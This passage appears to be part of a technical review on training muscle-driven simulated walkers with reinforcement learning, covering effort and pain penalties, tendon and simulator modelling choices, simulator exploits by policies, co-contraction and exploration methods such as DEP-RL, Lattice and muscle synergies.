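The defence is weaker for ground force. The threshold of 1.2 times body weight comes from measurements of human gait, but whether an ordinary step stays below it depends on how the researchers apply it. The equation in their methods adds the forces on both feet, while their main text describes a separate force for each foot. If each foot carries 0.7 times body weight as the load shifts from one to the other, the total exceeds the threshold but the force on each foot does not. In running, a natural stride also incurs the penalty.

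The terms in trajectory optimisation are not zero even during a normal step. Falisse and colleagues model passive torque with a stiffness that rises exponentially toward the ends of a joint's range and with damping whenever the joint moves, so a normal step also incurs a small penalty. Every step involves joint acceleration, so a penalty on acceleration directly shapes the gait.

A penalty is more convincing if it works in situations it wasn't tuned for. Schumacher and colleagues used the same pain weights in four bodies and two simulators. Van Den Bosch and colleagues adjusted theirs only for body size, but their results are hard to interpret. The muscle and bone impairments in their models explained on average 17% of the participants' deviations from normal gait, and at most 39%. The researchers attribute much of the rest to impaired motor control and to deformities they didn't model, although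 a cost function tuned on healthy walking could also contribute.

The pain terms from walking didn't stop the crossed-leg hoppers. This shows the limits of adding penalties one at a time, since designers can only penalize the loads they have thought of.

Experiments on people could provide evidence that doesn't depend on matching a normal walk. Falisse and colleagues suggest using braces to change the passive torque at a joint. Researchers could then check whether people change their gait as the cost function predicts. Falisse and colleagues expect joint acceleration to be harder to manipulate.

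## What simplified muscle and tendon models leave open

Even a well-chosen penalty depends on the forces and energies the muscle model calculates. If the model makes a movement easier than it is for a person, a policy can exploit the difference without being penalized. A simplification can also make a normal movement harder, which pushes the walker toward a gait that people don't use. Rigid tendons mostly make movements harder rather than easier.

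### What a stretching tendon does

Suppose the example flexor, with its maximum force of 3,000 N, pulls on a tendon 25 cm long that stretches by 5% at that force. The stretch is 1.25 cm, and if the tendon behaves like a simple spring it stores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3000\times 0.0125\approx 19\ \text{joules}.$$

A real tendon stores somewhat less energy than a simplified model tendon because it is softer at low force, and it loses a little of that energy as heat when it recoils.

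The tendon also changes how fast the fibres have to shorten. When the joint bends at 6 radians per second, muscle and tendon together shorten at 0.3 metres per second. With a rigid tendon, the fibres do all of this shortening, which is half their maximum speed, so they can produce only a sixth of their maximum force, or 25 N m at the joint. If a recoiling tendon supplies 0.2 metres per second, the fibres shorten at 0.1 metres per second and can produce half their maximum force, or 75 N m. A tendon recoils only while its force is falling, and at this rate a fully stretched one would be slack after about 0.06 seconds, which is long enough to help with a quick push-off.

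In walking, the Achilles tendon stretches during mid and late stance and recoils as the foot pushes off. *Insights into muscle metabolic energetics* compares this to a catapult. Because of the tendon, a muscle's activity can also change without a change in how its fibres shorten. Jessup and colleagues cite an experiment in which the gastrocnemius became more active as people walked up steeper slopes, but its fibres shortened no further and no faster because the tendon accounted for so much of the movement.

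A rigid tendon removes both benefits. The fibres have to follow every movement of the joint, and the energy they absorb on landing is lost. The walker therefore lacks an advantage that people have, mainly at the ankle, which makes a gait with little push-off more attractive than it should be.

### Tendon compliance and the energy cost of running

Uchida, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *Stretching Your Energetic Budget*, calculated how tendon compliance affects metabolic power in running. They used recordings of ten male distance runners at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second and a body model with 92 muscles. For each recording, they found the muscle activations with the smallest sum of squares that reproduced the movement, then estimated each muscle's metabolic power. They repeated the calculation with tendons that stretched by between 1% and 10% at the muscle's maximum force.

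At every speed, the runners used the least energy when the tendons stretched by 2 to 3%. At 2 metres per second, the choice of tendon changed whole-body metabolic power by up to 1.1 watts per kilogram, or about 13%. At higher speeds, very compliant tendons raised metabolic power by 4 to 7%.

Two calf muscles that share the Achilles tendon responded in opposite ways to a more compliant tendon. The soleus, which crosses only the ankle, used less energy because its fibres barely changed length during stance. At 2 metres per second, its heat from shortening and lengthening was 128 milliwatts per kilogram of body mass with the 2% tendon and 61 with the 10% tendon. The gastrocnemius also crosses the knee. Before the foot lands, the knee straightens and the ankle bends upward, which should stretch the gastrocnemius fibres toward their best length. A compliant tendon stretched instead, so the fibres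 stayed short and weak through stance, and the muscle needed more activation to produce a similar torque.

A model can therefore have the right average compliance and still get the balance between muscles wrong. Measurements on runners suggest a similar difference between joints. *Running Economy from a Muscle Energetics Perspective* reports that the most economical runners in a trained group had stiffer Achilles tendons than the others, but more compliant tendons at the kneecap.

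An effort cost may not reflect these differences. Squared activation summed over the whole body changed with tendon compliance much as metabolic power did. In the soleus, however, squared activation was nearly the same with both tendons, while energy use was much lower with the compliant one. Minimising squared activation would therefore do little to steer a policy towards using this saving.

Uchida and colleagues kept the recorded movement and ground forces the same for every tendon. Their results therefore show how the metabolic cost of a given run depends on the tendon, but not whether a runner with different tendons would run differently.

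It's also hard to say how compliant a modeller should make the tendons. Calf fibre lengths that other researchers measured in runners best matched the 10% tendon, even though the model used least energy at 2 to 3%. Ong and colleagues used 10% for the calf muscles of their planar walker and 4.9% for its other muscles. For walking, *Insights into muscle metabolic energetics* also found that a highly compliant Achilles tendon matched ultrasound images of the fibres better than a stiff one, and lowered the peak in metabolic rate at push-off. An elastic tendon can still store too little energy if it is too stiff. Afschrift and colleagues suspect that the Achilles tendon in their model is too stiff, which would help explain why its muscles do too much work.

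### Hyfydy and MuJoCo

The two engines that Schumacher and colleagues used for walking differ in how they model tendons and in many other ways. The details in the table come from their preprint.

| Feature | Hyfydy (H2190) | MuJoCo (MyoLeg) |
|---|---|---|
| Tendons | Elastic | Rigid |
| Angle between fibres and tendon | Varies | Doesn't vary |
| Muscle model | Detailed Hill-type, with fibre damping | Simplified Hill-type |
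| Shape of the foot | Three spheres | Convex mesh |
| Ground contact | Soft, with non-linear damping | Rigid |
| Friction limit | Cone | Pyramid |
| Time step | Adjusted to limit error, about 0.00014 s on average | Fixed, 0.001 s |

The friction limit is the largest sideways force a foot can apply before it slips. If the limit is modeled as a cone, it is the same in every direction. A pyramid is easier to calculate with because its sides are flat, but it gives the foot more grip in some directions than in others. A policy could in principle learn to push in the directions with the most grip.

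MyoLeg's walk matched human data less closely than H2190's, at 43% against 50%. It swayed from side to side, lacked a double-peaked ground force, and differed more from the human pattern in its ankle movement. The gap in the scores is not large, since MyoLeg's score varied by about 5 percentage points, and its training was less consistent from seed to seed.

Schumacher and colleagues suggest that elastic tendons and the other detailed features of Hyfydy could explain the more realistic walk. They also suggest that MyoLeg's muscle geometry and mesh-shaped feet might have made learning harder. They didn't change any of these features separately. The bodies also differ at the trunk and toes, and the Hyfydy models had weaker muscles in the walking experiments.

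The difference in muscle strength can't be the only cause of the swaying, because MyoLeg's trunk still swung strongly in the running experiments, where the researchers matched the muscle forces. A trunk without a joint at the pelvis doesn't prevent a good match with human walking either. H1622 has such a trunk, and of the four models, its walk matched people's best.

Rigid tendons don't rule out a double-peaked ground force. Li and colleagues describe one when their full-body model, which also runs in MuJoCo with rigid tendons, imitates recorded walking. But the recording guided that policy toward a normal step. Rigid tendons might still matter to a policy without a recording, because they make the push-off that produces the second peak take more energy.

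The direct test would be to retrain H2190 with rigid tendons and nothing else changed. The closest result comes from Miller, Umberger and Caldwell's sprinting model, which ran 26% slower without its elastic tissue. That shows an effect on top speed but gives little evidence about the form of a walk.

### A MuJoCo model with "elastic" tendons

One recent benchmark, MSK-Bench, seems to contradict this account of MuJoCo. Ou and colleagues run 22 tasks in MuJoCo with a 416-muscle body that they call an elastic-tendon model. Li and colleagues' MyoFullBody also has 416 muscles and runs in MuJoCo, but they state that its tendons are inelastic. The two bodies are probably the same, because Ou and colleagues also test the policy that Li and colleagues had already trained, which needs a body with matching muscles.

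The most likely explanation is loose wording. In MuJoCo, "tendon" means the whole path along which a muscle pulls, and this path changes length when the joint moves. Li and colleagues use the word the same way when they measure changes in "tendon length". A modeller can attach a spring to the path, but it acts alongside the muscle, not between the fibres and the bone, so it can't let the fibres shorten more slowly than the path. Unless Ou and colleagues added an elastic part in series with the fibres, their results are for rigid tendons.

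### Muscle paths and moment arms that jump

A model muscle follows a line from one bone to another that bends around simple shapes standing in for bone and soft tissue. When the joint moves far enough, the line can slip off one of these shapes or flip to the other side of it. The muscle's length then changes abruptly, and its moment arm may too.

If the flexor's moment arm jumps from 5 to 7 cm at a certain joint angle, the muscle can hold 75 N m past that angle with an activation of 0.36 instead of 0.5. This cuts a cubed-activation cost by 64%. Minimising that cost would strongly favour keeping the joint just past the jump, even if the posture looked odd.

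Li and colleagues measured how often such jumps occur when they fit human recordings to their body models. They counted a jump when a path's length changed in one frame by more than ten times its recent average change, and by at least 0.1% of its resting length. In 972 recordings of walking, turning and running, jumps occurred in 30% with one fitting method and 3% with another. In 252 more athletic recordings, including martial-arts kicks and crawling, the figures were 79% and 53%.

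The method with more jumps doesn't enforce joint limits, so it can put the body into postures that the muscle paths weren't built for. Some of the counted jumps may be real, since a very fast movement also changes a muscle's length quickly. Li and colleagues think that jumps and joint-limit violations hindered imitation by making some of the target motions impossible for the body to follow. A policy that isn't imitating a recording could avoid those postures or visit them, and nobody seems to have checked whether it learns to use them.

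They also found and corrected irregular jumps while building the models. Afschrift and colleagues instead replaced the paths with polynomials that give muscle length and moment arm as functions of the joint angles. They did this for speed, but it also prevents abrupt jumps because polynomials are smooth.

Representing a muscle as a single line also tends to overstate how much the muscle changes length, even where the path is smooth. Ong and colleagues compensated by setting the maximum shortening speed to 15 optimal lengths per second. In the example flexor, raising this speed from 10 to 15 increases the torque at 6 radians per second from 25 to 43 N m. The higher speed offsets the error if the line overstates the length change by 50%, but if the path is more accurate, it makes the modeled muscle faster than a person's.

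### Fatigue and earlier contractions

The standard Hill-type equations also leave out fatigue, so a simulated walker could stay in a deep crouch or hop on one leg for a whole episode. A penalty on cubed activation doesn't fix this, because it doesn't account for rest. Ten continuous seconds at an activation of 0.5 add the same penalty as ten separate seconds with long breaks between them, although the continuous effort would tire a person more. The omission matters less for an ordinary ten-second walk, which would hardly tire a person. Caggiano and colleagues' optional fatigue model would allow a direct test of the effect of fatigue.

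Hill-type models also calculate a muscle's force from its current state alone, ignoring the effect of its recent movement. A real muscle that has been stretched while active produces more force than its length and activation would predict. Afschrift and colleagues list this effect, called residual force enhancement, among the mechanisms their model omits, along with the elasticity of titin, a spring-like protein inside the fibre. The omission makes the model muscle too weak after a stretch, so the simulated walker needs extra activation just after the knee bends on landing.

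In the opposite effect, a real muscle is weaker for a while after it has shortened under load. The model muscle recovers at once, which could help an optimiser because it favours a gait with strong contractions in quick succession. Neither effect seems to have been tested with a learned walker.

### Strength and other generic parameters

Most models take their muscle strengths from a generic body and scale them. Errors in strength affect both the movements the walker can make and the effort calculated for them. If a muscle is 20% too strong, it needs 17% less activation to produce the same force, and an effort term based on cubed activation falls by 42%. An optimiser will therefore tend to shift work onto muscles that are modelled as too strong.

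Modellers sometimes raise muscle strength to make up for another simplification. Li and colleagues' model needed five times the normal muscle force for a vertical jump, which they explain as compensation for the missing tendon elasticity. Extra strength is a crude substitute, because a tendon helps only briefly and with energy it has already stored, whereas the strength is available in every posture and for any length of time. Muscles five times as strong also need only a fifth of the activation for a given force, which would divide a cubed-activation cost by 125. Li and colleagues used the stronger muscles to copy a recorded jump, and the recording limits what the policy can do with them. With only a speed reward, the same muscles would permit gaits that no person could produce.

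They report a similar result for activation speed. Raising the time constant from 0.01 to 0.05 seconds improved jumping performance, possibly because smoother dynamics are easier to learn. Measurements suggest an upper limit of about 0.015 seconds, so the less realistic muscle performed better.

Uchida and colleagues describe a milder version of the same compensation. Their model represents a muscle by one typical fibre, which exaggerates how much force the muscle loses when it changes length. They suggest that more detailed muscle models might not need the high force per unit of muscle area that modellers now assume.

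Generic parameters can also make a model overestimate how much energy a muscle uses. Jessup and colleagues found that the muscles that stabilise the hip seemed to contribute far too much to simulated metabolic power. A person can reduce the load on these muscles by leaning the trunk over the standing leg. A cost function that overestimates the muscles' energy use would therefore reward sideways swaying, which might contribute to the trunk sway in several simulated walkers. Jessup and colleagues calculated energy for recorded movement, so they couldn't test this.

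One test in Ou and colleagues' benchmark could help find gaits that depend on precise muscle strengths. They randomly raise or lower the muscle forces by up to 20% and measure how often the policy still succeeds. A gait that relies on one oversized muscle should fail more often than one that spreads the work across several muscles. But if every muscle is too strong, the body will still be too strong after a 20% change.

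### Energy that the muscles don't supply

Numerical error can add energy to a movement, so that the muscles have to supply less. A simple spring shows how. If a simulator moves a weight on a spring forward with the most basic method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step, the energy grows at every step by the factor

$$1+(\omega h)^2,$$

where $\omega$ is the natural frequency in radians per second and $h$ is the time step. At 100 radians per second and a step of 0.001 seconds, the energy grows by 1% per step and is 2.7 times as large after a tenth of a second. With a step of 0.00014 seconds, it grows by only 15% in the same time.

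Real physics engines use better methods, so these figures exaggerate the difference between MyoSuite and Hyfydy. But a fixed time step doesn't get shorter when a movement becomes hard to calculate, such as when a stiff foot hits the ground. The simulated cheetah in *DMAP* moved its legs at very high speed, which shows that policies do find errors of this kind, at least in a body without muscles.

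The evidence from muscle-driven bodies is more reassuring. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik's runner scored about the same on the contest server, which simulated it more accurately than they had in training. In Afschrift and colleagues' walker, ground contact removes too much energy rather than adding any.

An optimiser may also get energy from the starting conditions. Ong and colleagues let theirs set the walker's initial speed, which they note could add energy. For their 75 kg body, starting at 2 metres per second and slowing to 1.25 would provide about 92 joules. That is close to the 101 joules of positive work that the muscle fibres do per stride in Afschrift and colleagues' simulation. Ong and colleagues think the added energy had little effect on their results, because successive steps were very similar and they analysed the movement only after the first two. It could matter more in a short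 simulation scored from the start.

### How strong the evidence is for each simplification

The table sorts these gaps by how directly researchers have observed their effects.

| Status | Simplification | What an optimiser could gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit seen | Numerical error | Speed or energy that the actuators don't supply | The cheetah in *DMAP*, which has no muscles |
| Effect measured with an optimiser, no exploit shown | Rigid tendons | An advantage for gaits with little push-off | Sprinting speed fell by 26% without elastic tissue |
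| Effect measured with an optimiser, no exploit shown | Muscles too strong | More force for less effort | 10% more strength made Lin and Pandy's sprinter 5.9% faster |
| Effect measured without an optimiser | Wrong tendon compliance | Savings in muscles whose energy use is too low | Uchida and colleagues: up to 13% of running energy |
| Effect measured without an optimiser | Jumps in muscle paths | Extra leverage in certain postures | Li and colleagues: jumps in 3 to 79% of motions, depending on the recordings and fitting method |
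| Effect measured without an optimiser | Hip muscles too expensive | Savings from leaning the trunk | Jessup and colleagues: too large a share of simulated energy |
| Apparently untested | No fatigue | Tiring postures held indefinitely | None |
| Apparently untested | No effect of earlier contractions | Full force immediately after shortening | None |
| Apparently untested | Friction that depends on direction | Extra grip in some directions | None |
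| Apparently untested | Freely chosen starting speed | Energy for the first steps | Ong and colleagues judged the effect unlikely to matter |

None of the entries is a demonstrated exploit of the muscle equations. The clearest exploits by muscle-driven walkers, such as resting on the knee's end stop, involve the joints and contacts. This may mean that the muscle equations are hard to exploit, or that few people have looked. A muscle that recovers its force too quickly is less obvious in a video than an over-extended knee.

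### More realistic models with the same gait

Correcting a simplification should change the gait if the simplification matters, but some corrections seem to change it only slightly. *Elastic energy savings and active energy cost in a simple model* concludes that an elastic tendon is critical to the energy economy of running, but not to its spring-like mechanics. Active muscle can act like a spring by absorbing energy and then doing new work, but this uses more energy. A body with rigid tendons could therefore run with a normal-looking bounce but use too much energy.

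Changing the spring's stiffness in that model did change the total work and the details of the optimal trajectory. At 3.5 metres per second, with no penalty for changing force quickly, a stiffer spring was more economical because it stretched less and lost less energy. Adding that penalty could make a compliant tendon the better choice. The benefit of a realistic tendon therefore depends partly on what else the cost function includes.

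Uchida and colleagues cite a similar finding in people, that those with stiff and those with compliant Achilles tendons moved their ankles in similar ways. If natural differences in compliance have little effect on ankle movement, a modest error in a model's tendon may also have little effect, but a completely rigid tendon is well outside that natural range.

Other corrections did not make the simulation more realistic overall. When Afschrift and colleagues made the ground contact stiffer, the energy lost in it fell from 30 to 15 joules per stride, closer to the experimental estimate of 7.6. The muscles should then have had less energy to replace, but their fibres did more positive and negative work. With Margaria's rule, the estimated metabolic energy used in walking rose from 5.02 to 6.46 joules per kilogram per metre, further from the measured 3.0 to 3.5. Another error in the model probably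 kept the muscle work high.

Ground contact could still be important despite a result like this. When several parts of a model are wrong, correcting one can reveal an error that it had masked, so a modeller who judges each correction only by whether the gait improves might reject a good one.

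## Co-contraction and the surplus of muscles

Even with a perfect muscle model, a walker's muscles could share the work in more than one way. Two muscles that pull a joint in opposite directions can be active at the same time, and only the difference between their torques moves the joint. A walker that co-contracts its muscles can therefore have a normal-looking gait and normal net joint torques while using several times the effort a person would.

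### Measuring co-contraction

The flexor and extensor of the earlier joint can each exert 150 N m. To hold the joint still against a load that needs 30 N m of flexion, any pair of activations will do as long as the flexor's is 0.2 higher than the extensor's.

| Flexor | Extensor | Net torque | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes | Co-contraction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 30 N m | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0% |
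| 0.4 | 0.2 | 30 N m | 0.20 | 0.072 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 30 N m | 0.52 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 30 N m | 1.64 | 1.51 | 89% |

The index in the last column is one that Koelewijn and Van Den Bogert (2022), in *Antagonistic co-contraction can minimize muscular effort in systems with uncertainty*, use for a pair of opposed muscles. At each moment it takes the activity of the less active muscle, and it compares the total of this overlap with the total activity of both:

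$$\text{CCI} = \frac{2\int \min(a_f, a_e)\,dt}{\int (a_f + a_e)\,dt}$$

The co-contraction index is 0 when the muscles are never active at the same time and 100% when they are always equally active. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't measure how hard the muscles work. Activations of 0.6 and 0.4 give 80%, and so do activations of 0.06 and 0.04, which have a hundredth of the squared effort. The index is therefore more useful when reported with the effort.

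A real joint has several muscles on each side. One way to extend the index is to add up the torque on each side and use the two totals in place of the activations. Muscles that cross two joints complicate this. The gastrocnemius, for example, pulls on the knee as well as the ankle, and a movement may require a knee extensor to cancel that pull, which raises the index. The index for a walking person should therefore be low but not zero.

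A reward that depends only on how the body moves is the same for every row of the table. A penalty on squared activation is 13 times as large for the third row as for the first. An energy cost is also higher for the third row, which has five times as much active muscle. Every effort cost described so far would favour the first row, provided that its weight is large enough to matter next to the rest of the reward.

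### Why learners end up with stiff joints

An untrained policy sends commands that vary around the middle of their range. If each excitation is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 and the index of the commands is already 67%. The muscles then smooth the commands. With the time constants given earlier, a muscle that follows very rapid random commands settles at an activation of about 0.67, because activation rises faster than it falls. Both muscles stay near that level, so the index of their activations is close to 100% and the learner's joints are stiff from the start.

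Chiappa, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe a simple elbow controller in *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that shows how the pattern could persist. It sets the extensor to $0.5+\Delta\theta$ and the flexor to $0.5-\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the distance from the target angle. An error of 0.1 gives activations of 0.6 and 0.4, which is the wasteful pair from the table with the roles reversed. At the target, both muscles are still half activated and cancel each other. The researchers assumed this controller to simplify a calculation, whereas the elbow policy they trained learned to alternate between its flexors and extensors.

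To get from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0, both muscles have to relax together by the same amount. Suppose random exploration lowers only the extensor's activation, from 0.4 to 0.3. The squared effort falls by 0.07, but the net torque rises from 30 to 45 N m and the limb leaves its path. If the reward for accurate movement falls by more than the effort saving, the learner will tend to reject the change, even though the same reduction in both muscles would save effort without changing the net torque.

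Random changes to separate muscles also tend to cancel at the joint, as in the sprinting example, and the problem grows with the number of muscles. Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, calculate what happens when $n$ actuators replace one, each with $1/n$ of its strength. If every actuator receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the total force has variance

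$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 100 actuators, the typical random force is a tenth of what a single actuator would produce. A designer can't compensate by increasing the noise indefinitely, because each command has a maximum.

Stiff joints also resist disturbances immediately, without the policy having to react. The muscles oppose the knock from the earlier damping example with about 9 N m at activations of 0.2 and 0, but with at least 28 N m at 0.6 and 0.4. A policy in training constantly faces disturbances, including those from its own random exploration, so co-contraction could help it stay upright from the first episodes. Relaxing the muscles brings a reward only if the designer penalizes effort.

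The 2025 walking study by Schumacher and colleagues fits this account. Under their full reward, co-contraction was high early in training and declined as training went on. They compare this decline with that in people, who also co-contract less as they learn.

### DEP-RL

The first group of remedies changes how the learner explores. DEP-RL takes its name from differential extrinsic plasticity, a rule that Der and Martius published in 2015 for making robots explore their own bodies. It is a small controller, separate from the policy, with one sensor per muscle. The sensor value $s$ combines the muscle's length and force, and a matrix $C$ turns the sensor values into commands:

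$$u_t=\tanh(\kappa\, C s_t+h_t), \qquad \tau\,\dot C=-\dot s_t\,\dot s_{t-\Delta t}^{\top}-C$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the strength of the commands, $\tau$ sets how quickly the matrix changes, and $h_t$ is a slowly changing offset that keeps a joint from sticking at its limit. The matrix starts at zero and changes at every step. If muscle A tends to shorten just after muscle B has shortened, the rule builds a connection that activates A when B is short. Muscles on the same side of a joint shorten together because the skeleton connects them, so the rule soon activates them together. Muscles on the other side lengthen and receive the opposite command. The body then makes large, rhythmic movements within seconds, even though the controller starts with no information about which muscles belong together.

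This controller fills the learner's memory with experience before training starts. During training, it occasionally takes over all the muscles for a fixed time, then returns control to the policy. Adding its commands to the policy's, as with ordinary noise, made the movement chaotic.

In one test, a two-joint arm with six muscles had to reach targets while the researchers increased the number of its commands to as many as 600. Without DEP, the learning algorithm performed worse as the number of commands grew, but with DEP its performance hardly changed. In another test, the planar runner with 18 muscles learned to alternate its legs symmetrically in all five runs with DEP, but in only one of five without it. DEP also produced the fastest recorded run for a simulated ostrich with 120 muscles.

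The running tasks rewarded forward speed and did not penalize effort, so training did not discourage muscle activity that left speed unaffected. DEP found coordinated movements that plain noise missed, but Schumacher and colleagues acknowledged in the DEP-RL paper that the movements were not yet consistent with human motor control and that further work would need natural cost terms. In the walking study, they describe the remaining problems as large co-contraction and excessive bending of several joints.

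Better exploration can also lead a learner to an exploit. In the hopping task, the body earned 1 point for every step in which its centre of mass was above 1.08 metres. The learner never earned a point without DEP, but four of five policies learned to hop with it. The fifth raised a leg above its shoulders, which lifted the centre of mass without hopping. The muscles could produce this behaviour and it earned points, although it was hard to achieve and sensitive to disturbances.

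### Lattice

Chiappa and colleagues get coordinated noise from the policy itself. The last layer of the network turns a set of internal values $x$ into muscle commands $a = Wx$. Ordinary exploration adds independent noise to the commands. Their method, Lattice, also adds noise to $x$, so the noise passes through $W$ and has the covariance

$$W\Sigma_x W^{\top}+\Sigma_a,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ describes the internal noise and $\Sigma_a$ the remaining independent noise. Muscles that the policy has learned to use together receive similar random changes. Lattice can also hold the noise pattern for several steps, so that successive changes don't cancel.

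In the elbow example, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each muscle gives the joint's acceleration a variance proportional to $2\sigma^2$. Noise on $\Delta\theta$ that gives each muscle the same variance always changes the two muscles in opposite directions, so the acceleration's variance doubles to a value proportional to $4\sigma^2$.

The main test of Lattice on muscles used a simulated hand with 39 muscles. In reaching with the fingers and manipulating objects, policies trained with Lattice used 20 to 60% less energy than those trained with independent noise, and usually earned more reward. In tasks that prescribed the angle of every joint, Lattice saved no energy, and independent noise often did better. The researchers think that correlated noise prevents energy-intensive co-activation that a policy would otherwise have to compensate for. This is plausible, but lower energy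 use alone doesn't prove it, because a policy can also save energy by making fewer or smaller movements. Lattice's locomotion tests used torque-driven bodies, so they provide no evidence about muscle-driven gaits.

In the elbow example, noise on $\Delta\theta$ raises one muscle's activation as it lowers the other's, so the two always add up to 1. Exploring with this noise can't reveal that the arm would work as well with both muscles more relaxed. Only the independent part of the noise, or noise on another internal value that affects both muscles alike, could reveal that.

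### Commanding muscles in groups

Another approach has the policy command muscle synergies. A synergy is a fixed pattern of activation across several muscles, which the policy turns up or down with a single number. Berg, Caggiano and Kumar's *SAR* (synergistic action representation) and He, Zuo and colleagues' *DynSyn*, both from 2024, use this approach. Park and colleagues credit such methods with faster learning and greater robustness in bodies with many muscles, but consider it an open question whether they make movement more humanlike.

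Grouping muscles doesn't automatically prevent co-contraction. Suppose one pattern activates the example flexor fully and the extensor at a tenth, and a second pattern does the reverse. The first pattern alone produces 30 N m at a level of 0.22, with a co-contraction index of 18%. But a policy that sets the two patterns to 0.57 and 0.34 again activates the flexor at 0.6 and the extensor at 0.4. The patterns make economical movements easier to find but still allow wasteful ones. Lambda-Hold's reflex law also allows co-contraction, since a policy can make both muscles pull by lowering both of their threshold lengths.

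Park and colleagues took their patterns from ten walking strides of one man. They calculated the muscle activations that would reproduce each stride, then looked for a few patterns that could approximate them. If $M$ holds the activation of the 40 right-leg muscles over time, the method finds two matrices without negative entries such that

$$M\approx WH,$$

where the ten rows of $H$ are the patterns and $W$ gives the level of each over time. The policy sets ten levels for each leg and controls the ten trunk muscles separately, which makes 30 commands instead of 90.

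The calculation of $M$ minimized the sum of squared muscle commands plus a penalty on helper forces, so it would have removed most co-contraction that the movement didn't need, even if the man had used some. The patterns therefore bring an effort penalty into the controller, in addition to the one in the reward.

They compared both this policy and the one that controls every muscle separately to recordings of people at speeds from 0.7 to 1.8 metres per second and on slopes of 5 degrees. They divided each error by the typical difference between two people, so a value of 1 means the simulation differs from a person about as much as people differ from each other.

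| Measure | Separate control | Grouped control |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements with an error above 3 | 23 | 7 |
| Measurements with an error above 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest error in a joint angle | 7.98 (knee, in swing) | Below 5 |
| Largest error in a joint moment | 8.56 (knee, just after contact) | 4.54 (hip, just after contact) |

The knee improved most with grouping. With separate control, its angle in swing changed in the wrong direction as the walker sped up, while the grouped policy followed the human trend. The grouped policy was worse at the hip, where the angle had a larger constant offset. In each case the researchers analysed the policy with the highest reward, so they didn't favour either method by picking its most human-looking result.

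These results support grouping as a way to get more humanlike knee motion and moments, but they don't show that grouping reduced co-contraction. A joint moment is a net torque, so it is the same in every row of the first table, and Park and colleagues report no co-contraction index. They compared their results with EMG using correlation, which doesn't change when a constant level of activity is added.

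### Remedies for search and remedies for waste

The methods differ in whether they help the learner find a relaxed gait or give it a reason to prefer one.

| Method | What it changes | Effect on co-contraction |
|---|---|---|
| DEP-RL | Exploration | No charge; much remained |
| Lattice | Exploration | No charge; less energy in hand tasks, index unknown |
| SAR and DynSyn | Commands | Depends on which muscles share a pattern |
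| Park and colleagues' synergies | Commands | Favours economical patterns; the reward also charges for effort |
| Penalty on activation | Reward | Charges for it |
| Penalty on the number of active muscles | Reward | Charges for it above a threshold |
| Learned torque limits and effort function | Actuators and reward | Excludes it |

Schumacher and colleagues added the count of active muscles to the 2025 walking reward partly because people's leg muscles co-contract little throughout the gait cycle. However, the count can miss co-contraction when a muscle's activation is below the threshold of 0.15. In the example joint, activations of 0.34 and 0.14 supply the required 30 N m and count as one active muscle, yet the co-contraction index is 58%. The penalty on cubed activation must discourage the co-contraction that the count misses, and it is about five times as large for this pair as for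 activations of 0.2 and 0.

The method in the last row, from *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, assumes no co-contraction, so the walker cannot stiffen a joint when that would help.

A search method and an effort penalty work best together. Even a good search won't favor relaxed muscles unless effort is penalized, and with a poor search the learner may respond to the penalty only by switching its muscles off, as happened when effort weights were too high early in training. Training for the 2025 walkers combined DEP-RL with effort penalties, and their co-contraction fell.

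### When co-contraction saves effort

People co-contract too, especially when a task is unfamiliar or their balance is uncertain. Researchers have often called this inefficient and explained it as extra effort spent on staying stable. Koelewijn and Van Den Bogert argue that co-contracting can take less effort than the alternatives.

Most predictive simulations of gait can't show this because nothing unexpected happens in them. If the optimiser knows every force in advance, it can always plan the same movement with less effort by relaxing the opposing muscle. Adding random disturbances doesn't change the best controller for a linear system with the usual quadratic cost. But muscles aren't linear. Their stiffness and damping grow with activation, so a controller can use extra activation in advance to resist a disturbance it can't predict.

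The researchers tested this on the simplest possible body, a 1 kg weight on a 50 cm rod that two opposed muscles had to keep upright for 20 seconds. A random torque pushed the rod every tenth of a second. Each muscle received the command

$$u = u_0 \pm \left[K_P\,\theta(t-\Delta t)+K_D\,\omega(t-\Delta t)\right],$$

where $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the rod's angle and speed and $\Delta t$ is a nerve delay. The bracket is the reaction to a disturbance, with opposite signs for the two muscles. The constant $u_0$ activates both equally, so it sets the level of co-contraction. An optimiser chose $u_0$, $K_P$ and $K_D$ to minimise the average squared commands while keeping the typical deviation within 5 degrees. For comparison, the researchers also fixed $u_0$ at 0.01, the lowest activation the software allows.

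| Nerve delay | Effort, reaction only | Effort, co-contraction allowed | Index, co-contraction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1.4% |
| 5 ms | 0.067 | 0.064 | 9.9% |
| 10 ms | 0.120 | 0.096 | 29.9% |
| 15 ms | Too imprecise | 0.134 | Not given |
| 25 ms | Too imprecise | 0.207 | Not given |

With a delay of 10 milliseconds, co-contraction reduced the effort by 20%. A delayed reaction arrives after the rod has already moved, so it has to be strong, whereas a stiff joint resists at once. The optimal reaction was also weaker when co-contraction was available, with $K_P$ falling from 2.8 to 1.7. At delays of 15 milliseconds and above, reaction alone couldn't meet the required precision. Slower muscles had a similar effect to slower nerves. With an activation time constant of 30 milliseconds and no nerve delay, co-contraction reduced the effort by about 6%.

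The benefit of co-contraction nearly disappeared when there was no delay. A little co-contraction still helped in some harder tasks with stronger disturbances, but the saving was at most 0.4% and the index was below 3%.

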